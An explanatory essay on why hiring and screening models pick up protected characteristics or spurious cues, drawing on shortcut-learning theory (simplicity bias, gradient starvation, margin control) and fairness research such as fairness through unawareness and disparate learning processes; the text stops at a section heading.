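# Steering Models Away from Protected Characteristics and Spurious Cues in Hiring and Similar Decisions

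## The proposal and the terms it uses

Employers use machine-learning models to help screen job applicants, and lenders and other institutions use similar models for their own decisions. Such a model learns a rule from examples, but several different rules usually fit the same examples. Some of those rules depend on an applicant's race or sex, and some depend on a pattern that holds in the examples only by accident. One proposed remedy is to shape training so that the model tends to learn a rule that uses neither. If this works, the model should discriminate less and make fewer mistakes on applicants who differ from those in the examples.

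In machine learning, *inductive bias* is a learning process's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The proposal is to choose a hiring model's inductive bias deliberately, to reduce discrimination and improve reliability.

### Two ways to build a hiring model

Most algorithmic hiring tools work at the screening stage, where an employer rejects some applicants and picks out others for attention. *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a policy brief from the US research institution Brookings, describes the standard case. The employer collects past examples, such as the résumés of current employees, and pairs each with a recorded outcome, called the label, such as the person's sales figures. A training algorithm then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, and the finished model scores new applicants.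 A person typically makes the final choice, although Upturn (2018), a US non-profit, found that such tools often automate rejections.

A classifier is a model that sorts or scores inputs in this way. A cue is anything in a résumé that the classifier can use to reach its score, such as the keyword "product manager", the name of a college, or the length of the text. The classifier's learned solution is the rule it actually applies after training, which may differ from the rule its makers intended.

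The best-known failure of a hiring classifier involves a tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool, which gave candidates one to five stars, did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and gave lower scores to people who had studied at either of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured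 verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally. According to Dastin's sources, the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides its problems with gender, the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

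Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the case as an example of shortcut learning, in which a model adopts a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They describe the models as trained on previous human decisions and add that removing applicants' names would not have helped. Both points go a little beyond Dastin's account, which does not specify what outcome the models learned to predict. The case shows that a model can pick up signs of gender that nobody asked it to use. It is weaker evidence about remedies, because Amazon abandoned the project before anyone reported whether the edits had worked.

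A newer kind of screening requires no training by the employer. A recruiter gives a job posting, a résumé and an instruction in ordinary English to a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In a typical test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) told each of fourteen models that it was an HR hiring manager, gave it the posting and one candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) notes that individual recruiters use language models ad hoc and that companies also build them into recruitment pipelines.

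The recruiter can ask for a score from 0 to 100, or for a choice among several résumés, instead of a yes or no. A model that looks even-handed in one format may behave differently in another. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the same score meant different things from one model to another, and that a model could change a résumé's score without changing its shortlist recommendation. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers deleted three required qualifications. When a model compared several résumés at once, their order affected which one it selected.

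Fine-tuning lies between the two approaches. It trains an already trained model further on a smaller, specific dataset, sometimes of only a few hundred labelled examples. Employers and vendors can influence how a model learns if they train or fine-tune it, but if they only write prompts, they have to rely on whatever the model's developer did.

### Proxies, unfair labels and changed conditions

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) defines a good screening model as one that identifies the better candidate from job-relevant qualifications and ignores irrelevant factors. The most obvious factors to exclude are protected characteristics, which are attributes such as race, sex, age or disability that the law forbids using as the basis for a decision. Vendors typically keep these out of their models' inputs, according to Brookings, but the remaining inputs still contain information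 about them.

The reason is that other cues act as proxies, which are permitted cues that carry information about a protected characteristic. Brookings gives the example of a model that scores applicants higher if they played lacrosse. Experience of team sports may have some real connection with success at work, but affluent white men are also more likely to have played lacrosse, so a preference for lacrosse players can favor them. Because the cue may be partly relevant, deleting it may also remove useful information.

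Label bias is error in the recorded answers that favours one group. Suppose an employer trains a model to predict performance reviews in which managers unfairly marked women down. A model that predicts those reviews accurately will reproduce the unfairness and still score well on an ordinary accuracy check. Past hiring decisions raise the same problem, and Upturn warns that predictions based on them can reproduce inequity even when a tool explicitly ignores race, gender and age.

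A model can also fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, an employer might train a model on applicants in a city and then use it in a rural area. If good performance in the city happened to go with experience at one large local firm, that firm's name would be a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where the model is used.

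Some researchers define "spurious" differently. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) counts a correlation as spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to the task as people intend it, even if the correlation holds in the world. Its example is a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background of the photograph. Waterbirds do appear more often on water, but the task is to recognise the bird. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature. This definition therefore requires someone to specify the task, and in hiring people often disagree about what the task is.

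### What inductive bias means

In everyday speech, a biased decision is an unfair one. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) defines bias broadly, as the violation of some relevant standard of symmetry. A phrase like "racial bias" usually refers to unequal treatment of people in different groups. Inductive bias is unequal treatment of possible conclusions, which every learner needs in order to infer anything beyond its training data. The classic definition of inductive bias, which Gordon and desJardins quote from Mitchell (1980), is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

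AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, gives the example of someone who notes how energetic they feel at various moments over a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The result is a reasonable approximation near the data. Far from the data, the line keeps rising or falling, whereas real energy goes up and down from day to day. More measurements would not fix this, because almost every curve the method can produce behaves the same way outside the data.

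The effect is easier to see when several cues are available. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and shape. The design of a convolutional network, a common type of image model, would have prevented this shortcut.

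That example illustrates the narrow sense of the term, which covers properties of the learning machinery:

- the architecture, i.e. how the network's parts connect and what each part computes;
- the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training;
- regularisation, meaning penalties or restrictions that discourage some solutions.

In the broad sense, inductive bias covers any training choice that determines which of several equally good solutions the model learns. Geirhos and colleagues include the training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds the order of the training material, how the system splits text into units, and even the inference setup (how people run the finished model).

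Most practical work on hiring needs the wide sense, because developers more often alter data and training objectives than design new architectures. But the wide sense covers so many methods that success with one is little evidence that another will work. It also blurs the definition somewhat. If a developer adds examples in which equally qualified men and women receive the same label, a rule that favours men fits the data less well than before, so the change affects both which solutions fit the data and which one training picks.

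### The argument in five steps

Put as an argument, the proposal runs as follows:

1. Many different solutions fit the training data about equally well.
2. The tendencies of the training process settle which of them the model learns.
3. Developers can change those tendencies.
4. A model steered away from a cue in training will not use that cue in its decisions.
5. A model that does not use the cue will discriminate less and fail less often on new data.

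*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence for the first two steps. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They then fine-tuned each copy twenty times for each of two tasks. The first task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To look for gender cues, the researchers checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with women's share of the workers in each profession.

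All the models did about equally well on the first task, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the second task, which was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy and reliance on gender were only weakly related, so a model did not need strong gender associations to do well. But none of the models was free of them, and which random seed produces weaker ones is a matter of luck. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training selects among solutions than that developers can direct the selection.

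In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer narrow evidence for this. They trained small networks on collages that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, where either half was enough to give the right answer. Networks with the standard activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input, relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. This fits neural networks' general tendency to favour simple cues. The researchers then learned two new activation functions, one tuned for each half of the image, and each shifted the network towards that half.

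The control was incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and after long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on simple features. Teney and colleagues also needed validation images in which only one half predicted the answer. A hiring version would need trustworthy cases in which gender and merit would lead to different decisions, and an employer with biased records may have few of them.

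Label bias undermines the first step of the argument, that the two solutions are equally good by the usual measure. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between data that leave the choice of solution open and data in which the unwanted cue improves the fit. If past recruiters favoured men, a model that uses gender will predict their decisions better than one that does not. A developer can still steer the model away from gender, but has to accept a lower score for predicting the old decisions and argue that the score measured the wrong thing.

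In the fourth step, much depends on what counts as the cue. Amazon could neutralise the word "women's" and leave every other sign of gender in place. A common vendor practice has the same weakness. According to Brookings, vendors test a model for unequal selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to them, and retrain the model. They hope that a model without access to "lacrosse" will use words that apply to everyone, such as "sport" or "team", but it might also use another proxy. Reducing the influence of proxies is the most common approach, according to a survey of algorithmic hiring summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) applies the idea during training, with two methods that reduce gender information while a recruitment tool based on BERT or the related model RoBERTa learns.

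Developers can also edit a model after training, for instance by suppressing the part of its internal values that encodes gender. This doesn't change the inductive bias, because training has already produced the model. AISafety.info makes the same point about the energy curve, noting that pasting copies of the fitted section end to end would create a repeating pattern but wouldn't change the tendency of the line-drawing method. Such edits are still a useful test of the fourth step. If an experimenter suppresses a model's information about gender and its decisions still differ between otherwise identical men and women, then either some of the information survived or the model recovered it another way. Steering during training could fail in the same way.

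The last step is meant to reduce both discrimination and failures on new data, but these require different conditions. Excluding a cue reduces discrimination only if the model does not use a proxy in its place and the labels are not themselves unfair. It reduces failures on new data only if the cue was unreliable to begin with. A college's name may be both a proxy for race and a poor guide to performance elsewhere, in which case excluding it helps with both. But a cue that the law forbids can remain predictive wherever the employer uses the model, and an unreliable cue can be unrelated to any protected group.

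## What learning theory says about why models pick up some cues

Developers train nearly all neural networks by gradient descent. A network starts with random weights, its adjustable numbers. At each step, the training program measures the loss on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, each step uses a small random batch of examples. The procedure does not consider what a cue means or whether the law allows it. Which cues a network uses depends partly on how well each one predicts the training labels and partly on how quickly the network can learn it.

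### A résumé word and a work sample

Suppose an employer trains a model on past hires, half of whom performed well. The model's two cues are whether a certain word appears in the résumé and whether the person passed a work sample. The word matches later performance for 90% of the hires and the work sample for 85%, and the two cues err independently. A second firm then adopts the model. The word matches performance for only 50% of that firm's applicants, no better than chance, while the work sample still matches for 85%.

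In the training data, the two cues conflict for 22% of people. The word is correct for 13.5% of people and the work sample for the other 8.5%. The most accurate rule therefore follows the word in every conflict, which gives the same decisions as ignoring the work sample.

| Model | Training accuracy | Training loss | Accuracy at second firm | Loss at second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 90% | 0.33 | 50% | 1.20 |
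| Work sample only | 85% | 0.42 | 85% | 0.42 |
| Both cues, weighted to fit the training data | 90% | 0.22 | 50% | 0.75 |

The loss here is cross-entropy, the standard choice for classifiers, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what happened. A model that assigned everyone a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69, and both models that use the word do worse than that at the second firm. The third model, which doesn't use the word, is the only one that still works there, although it has the worst training loss of the three.

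The employer could not have foreseen this from the training loss, which depends only on the training records. Those records would be the same if the word still predicted performance at the second firm. Testing the model on held-back hires from the first firm would not help either, since the word is right for 90% of them too. The employer would need data from the second firm, or a reason to think that the word's connection with performance was specific to the first.

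In this example, the model relies on the word because it is the better predictor in training. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists this situation, where the relevant cue is noisier than the spurious one, as one cause of shortcut learning. Most of the theory concerns a more puzzling case, in which a network relies on one cue even though another predicts equally well or better.

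### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's complexity by the fewest straight pieces needed to form the boundary between two classes. A cue is simplest if one cut-off separates the classes, as when more years of experience always mean a better hire. If an employer wants only people with three to seven years' experience, the model needs two cut-offs, so the cue is more complex.

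Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, given one simple cue and one complex cue, learns to rely almost exclusively on the simple one, even though either cue alone would give perfect accuracy. The weights on the complex cue barely move from their random starting values. In experiments with more cues, they scrambled some after training to see which mattered. Scrambling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex cues had no effect, even when there were 249 complex cues and only one simple cue.

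Another of their experiments is closer to a hiring problem, because the simple cue was the worse predictor. It could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex cue could give 100%. The networks relied on the simple cue alone and reached about 95% on new data of the same kind. When the researchers removed that cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Neither tuning the learning rate and other training settings nor combining several networks solved the problem.

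These datasets were artificial, which Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute to the lack of a general definition of a "feature". They defined the term and showed the bias more generally for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also affect fairness when there is no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can harm a group even in balanced data, if that group's examples are more complex for the model to classify.

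Gradient starvation may explain why a network fails to learn the better cue later on, which simplicity bias alone does not explain. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The margin *m* is the model's score in favour of the correct answer, so it is positive when the model is right and larger when the model is more confident in that answer. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and an example's effect on the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. Once the résumé word has given an applicant a margin of 5, that applicant contributes almost nothing to further learning, including learning about the work sample.

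In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) turned this into a theorem. They say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features have unequal strength and their learning is coupled. The proof covers two classes and two features, in a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights.

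To illustrate the problem, they describe a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Once the network can read the arrows, it gets every answer right, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They add that starvation can also be useful, because if the dominant feature also holds in new data, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting, or learning chance patterns in the training set.

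### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties of a cue that earlier work had often treated as one: predictivity, which is how often the cue points to the right label in the training data, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

The experiments varied a cue's availability in two ways. Amplification makes the cue larger in the input or repeats it. Nesting encodes the cue through a series of transformations that the network has to undo. By analogy, a word that recurs throughout a résumé is amplified, while the quality of the reasoning in a written work sample is nested.

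For each trained network, the researchers measured how much more it relied on the easy cue than a statistically optimal classifier would. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the easy one. When the easy cue was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even if it was less predictive than the hard one. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. A standard image model trained to classify birds also relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the model better at recognising birds against a misleading background.

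The theory behind these results gives a formula for the trade-off. It covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. Let *a* be a cue's amplification, and let *μ* be a number that rises with its predictivity. For cues 1 and 2, the network favours the more available cue whenever

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) > 0.

In this set-up, a cue with *μ* = 1 is right 84% of the time, and a cue with *μ* = 2 is right 98% of the time. If the weaker cue has three times the amplification, the first bracket is 9 − 4, so the network is more sensitive to the weaker cue. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, and it approximates the exact formula for ReLU networks.

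Hermann and colleagues also proved that linear networks, which have no such nonlinear units, are not biased towards available cues. That does not make linear models safe, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show. They analysed a linear network trained on data that form clusters, most of which share the shortcut. In the simplest case, the weight that the trained network gives to the feature typical of a cluster is

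πr / (σ² + πr²),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *r* is its distance from the origin and *σ*² is how widely examples scatter within clusters. Take *r* = 1, and compare a cluster holding 45% of the data with one holding 5%. If *σ*² is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the common pattern counts more than six times as much. If *σ*² is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83.

The imbalance therefore comes from scatter, which is mostly absent from the tightly clustered data in Hermann and colleagues' proof. Real applicants vary a great deal, so if most of an employer's successful past hires shared a similar background, even a simple linear model could give signs of that background extra weight just because they were common.

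### The XOR proof

All the theorems so far simplify the network or show little about how two cues interact during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network from its random initialization to a final error rate.

Each example in their model is a list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the spurious cue, which equals the label except in a share *λ* of the examples. The remaining entries are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains by ordinary SGD, with fresh examples at every step.

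The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, large batches, and a number of hidden units that grows with *d*. It also requires *λ* to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log *d*, so exceptions to the spurious cue become very rare. Under these conditions, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and 0% where it does not. This happens after about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious cue.

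The proof divides training into stages. In the first, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious cue takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two then reinforce each other, and the spurious cue's weights grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow in proportion to their size, but the constant push they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the time they might catch up, the network's predictions on most examples are already confident, so the gradients shrink and the XOR weights almost stop growing. This pattern resembles gradient starvation, but the proof doesn't assume that the network is almost linear in its weights.

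The requirement that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the dataset grows excludes the résumé word, which is wrong for 10% of people at any dataset size. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a 10% exception rate with 100 entries and saw the spurious cue dominate through the same stages. With more exceptions, networks eventually learned XOR too, but kept the spurious cue in a separate set of units.

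In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), where *λ* is the share of examples that are exceptions to the easy rule. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so a network learns the better rule mainly from the cases in which the easy one fails. A firm whose past hires almost all fit one pattern has few such cases in its data. The network in the simulations also had an easier task than a hiring model would, because XOR always gives the right label, whereas the work sample is wrong for 15% of people.

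### Margin control

If ordinary training has an unhelpful tendency, a developer can try to replace it. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do this without identifying the shortcut.

In one experiment, researchers trained a linear model in the ordinary way on 1,000 examples, each made up of 300 numbers. One number always equalled the label. Another, ten times larger, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but got fewer than 40% right in a test where the larger number agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

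The cause was the kind of solution gradient descent finds. When a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, training with cross-entropy moves towards the rule that gives the largest minimum margin for a given size of weights. Because the shortcut entry was large, a small weight on it gave a large margin for the 90% of examples where it was right. The model fitted the other 10% by memorising their noise, which did not help on new examples. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens whenever there are few enough exceptions, enough noise entries and a large enough shortcut.

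Puli and colleagues' remedy is to aim for equal margins instead of large ones. If a cue determines the label completely, a rule based on that cue alone can give every example the same margin. A rule that also uses the shortcut gives larger margins to the examples where the shortcut is right. They proved that in the linear problem, when there are more examples than entries, only the rule that uses the perfect cue alone has equal margins.

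They call loss functions that push margins towards equality margin control, and tested four of them. The simplest is

loss(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + c·m²,

where *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. The second grows with the square of the margin, so the total falls to a minimum and then rises again. With *c* = 0.1, the minimum is at a margin of about 1.2. Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced the same penalty earlier, under the name spectral decoupling, to stop one feature from starving another. The other three versions use a gentler penalty on large margins, shrink large margins before computing the loss, or reverse the loss beyond a chosen threshold.

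Puli and colleagues tested all four on standard datasets with known shortcuts, without using labels for the shortcut in training or in choosing settings. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst. For predicting blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is a shortcut, it rose from 57.5% with ordinary training to between 70.3% and 76.7%. It rose from 69.1% to between 74.5% and 78.7% for telling waterbirds from landbirds, and from 60.7% to between 65.6% and 67.8% for detecting toxic online comments. Every version improved on ordinary training in every dataset, though these figures are averages of only two runs and the worst-off groups still had a good deal of error.

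The guarantee depends on a cue that completely determines the label. That is plausible when the label is hair colour in a photograph, but much less so when it is job performance. In the résumé example, the work sample is right for only 85% of people, so no rule based on it can give everyone the same positive margin.

Margin control would not change any decisions in that example, at least for a model with plenty of data and only those two cues. The word is right for 61% of the people whose cues conflict. The penalty limits the size of the model's score, but a score of any given size has a lower average loss if it agrees with the word. The model therefore becomes less confident but still follows the word, and its accuracy is still 90% in training and 50% at the second firm. The same argument applies to all four versions.

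One experiment seems to contradict this. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. The colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was therefore the better cue in training, as the résumé word was. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Spectral decoupling gave 70.0% and 68.4%.

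The penalty can move a real network away from a more predictive cue. But the researchers chose its settings using the test images, as is customary for this dataset, and they caution that they were only probing what the method can do. A developer with only the training data would see accuracy fall by 21 percentage points and have no obvious reason to accept that.

Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can still dominate a linear network's decisions even when a method such as spectral decoupling controls the margins, because the imbalance between common and rare clusters remains. They conclude that the tendency towards large margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. A developer who uses margin control therefore still has to check whether the model depends on shortcuts.

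### When nobody names the unwanted cue

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on data like the training data, as theirs for BERT can. A general preference for some cues over others can then affect which of these models training produces. If the résumé word and the work sample each predicted performance perfectly in training, a preference for less available cues could lead the model to use the work sample without reducing training accuracy. But someone would have to choose that preference on other grounds, because it would not improve training accuracy.

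In unsupervised learning, a model sees examples without labels. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this kind of learning cannot split data into the separate factors that produced them, such as the shape and colour of an object, without assumptions about the model and the data.

The reason is that a different set of factors, each a mixture of the true ones, can produce exactly the same data. For instance, if two independent factors follow the same bell curve, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors, each a blend of the old ones, and the cloud looks the same. No amount of unlabelled data can show which pair of axes is the real one.

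A hiring model does have labels, but they record performance, not gender. The model can learn from them what predicts performance, but not which part of that information reflects skill and which part reflects gender. To separate the two, a developer has to supply further information or assumptions.

Any general preference for some cues over others assumes something about what unwanted cues are like. Margin control assumes that some other cue determines the label, and a preference for complex cues assumes that the unwanted ones are simple. These assumptions are reasonable for image backgrounds but less reasonable for protected characteristics, because signs of gender may be as obvious as the word "women's" or spread thinly across a whole résumé. A legitimate cue, such as the licence a nurse needs to practise, may also be the easiest to extract.

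A general preference can make a network use good evidence it would otherwise have neglected, even if nobody names the cue. It cannot separate lawful cues from unlawful ones, because that distinction is not in the data, and it cannot reliably stop the network from using a cue that predicts the training labels better than anything else. To rule out such cues, developers need information beyond the ordinary training labels. They can label the unwanted cue, or collect records from several firms where its reliability differs. Invariant risk minimisation is based on the second approach.

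## What fairness theory says about which cues to exclude

Before developers can steer a model away from unwanted cues, someone has to decide which cues are unwanted. Protected characteristics and spurious cues are different categories, because a cue can be forbidden or spurious without being both.

### Four cues compared

| Cue | Does it still predict the label in use? | May the employer use it? |
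|---|---|---|
| Background of a bird photograph | No | Yes, but it is no help |
| Gender, where past hiring decisions were biased | Yes, while recruiters stay biased | No |
| Strength test for firefighters | Yes | Yes, if the job needs the strength |
| Gap in employment | Sometimes | People disagree |

The background of an image is the easy case for exclusion. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water, from those created by sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Better data collection can remove the second kind. In both cases, nobody loses anything if the model relies on the bird instead.

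More data will not stop a model trained on biased decisions from using gender. If recruiters hire 60% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women, gender helps predict their decisions in every year and at every branch where that gap persists. Comparing records from several firms can expose cues whose predictive value varies between firms, but it would not expose gender if recruiters at all of them shared the bias.

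The strength test correlates with sex too, but it measures something the work requires. A developer who removed every cue that correlates with sex would lose that measurement. The employer can separately investigate whether a particular test requires more strength than the job needs.

An employment gap may mean someone's skills are out of date, or that they spent a year caring for a child or recovering from an illness. People could agree on all the statistics about gaps and still disagree about whether an employer may count one against a candidate.

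Some researchers nevertheless treat all such cues as one problem. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, measures a model's bias with a single formula,

I(Ŷ; A | Y),

where *Ŷ* is the model's decision, *Y* is the recorded label and *A* is either a protected characteristic or a spurious feature. The formula gives the amount of information that the decision carries about *A* among people with the same label. It suits the bird photographs. But a model that copied the biased recruiters exactly would have *Ŷ* equal to *Y* for everyone, and its measured bias would be zero. Mehta accepts that the equivalence can fail when a supposedly spurious feature is a real cause of the outcome, and warns that misclassifying an attribute could lead developers to use a method that amplifies bias.

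### Leaving out the protected characteristic

Researchers use the terms "fairness through unawareness" and "fairness through blindness" for the common practice of withholding a protected characteristic from a model. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out that even proxies that nobody has noticed can defeat this practice. They cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting this information from his own online profile would probably not have hidden it.

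Proxies that are each weak can together reveal an applicant's sex. Suppose that 25 details of a résumé each match the applicant's sex 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among them will be right for about 85% of applicants, and a vote among 101 such details will be right for about 98%. An employer who inspected the details one by one would not find any that looked like a record of sex.

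Ignoring group membership can also lead an employer to choose the wrong people. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and whose less talented students go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. A firm that recruits from finance without considering group membership will get the majority's best candidates and the minority's weaker ones, even if it selects both groups at the same rate. To infer talent correctly from an applicant's field, the firm would need to know which group the applicant belongs to.

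Their own proposal is that similar people should receive similar treatment. Someone defines a task-specific distance *d*, from 0 to 1, between any two applicants, and their chances of selection may differ by at most *d*. If two people are 0.05 apart and one has a 60% chance, the other's chance must be between 55% and 65%.

The rule compares people and needs no list of forbidden cues, but someone has to set the distances between them. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might set these distances, or a civil rights organisation might propose them, and that the public could criticise the result. They call justifying the measure one of the hardest parts of their approach. In the employment gap example, people would then argue about the distance between two candidates who differ only in the gap.

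### Equal outcomes from a group-blind model

A developer who finds that hiding applicants' sex from a model isn't enough may also require, during training, that the model select men and women at similar rates. The finished model still doesn't receive an applicant's sex. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes. They are one way to steer what a model learns, and the paper shows how they can go wrong.

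The example uses 2,000 simulated applicants, half of them women. Men have 11 years of work experience on average and women have 5. Hair length runs from 0 to 35, with an average of 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men. Past employers looked only at experience, and hired someone with *w* years of it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(25.5 − 2.5w)).

An applicant therefore had a 5% chance with 9 years, 50% with 10.2 and 99% with 12. These figures imply that employers hired about 55% of the men and 15% of the women.

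An ordinary classifier trained on these records used experience and ignored hair length. Lipton and colleagues then applied a published method for equalising selection rates. It nearly equalised them, with women's rate at about 105% of men's, but did so by rewarding long hair. The new model rejected several women with at least 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience would not have been enough for the ordinary classifier.

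Men average 6 more years of experience than women, and women's hair averages 9.7 units longer than men's. If a score counts each unit of hair length as 0.62 years of experience, the average man and the average woman both score about 15.8. A woman with 12 years' experience and a hair length of 3 then scores 13.9, while a man with 7 years' experience and a hair length of 20 scores 19.4. With any cut-off between those two scores, the employer hires the man and rejects the woman.

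Ordinary inputs can act as proxies for gender, just as hair length could, though no sensible employer would give a model that. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a model that reaches equal rates by favouring applicants from subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from machine learning. This would disadvantage a woman who specialised in machine learning.

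Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other information in the files predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The method for equalising rates still changed 43 students from accepted to rejected, including five women whose files resembled men's.

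Their alternative is to score everyone as usual and then set a separate cut-off for each group. They proved that this gives the highest possible accuracy for any required balance of selection rates. An employer closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy by accepting the highest-scoring women it had rejected and rejecting the lowest-scoring men it had accepted, which is what separate cut-offs do. In the simulated data, cut-offs of about 7 years for women and 13 for men would select roughly 37% of women and 38% of men, without changing how anyone ranks within their own sex. On the admissions files, separate cut-offs brought women's admission rate to nearly 100% of men's and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

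The alternative requires the employer to use an applicant's sex when making the decision, which the law may not allow. Steering may also avoid the problem in the hair example. That problem came from demanding equal rates, since the ordinary model had never used hair. A developer who only wants a model to ignore gender does not have to demand equal rates, unless the method for removing gender equalizes the rates anyway.

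### Why independence forces equal selection rates

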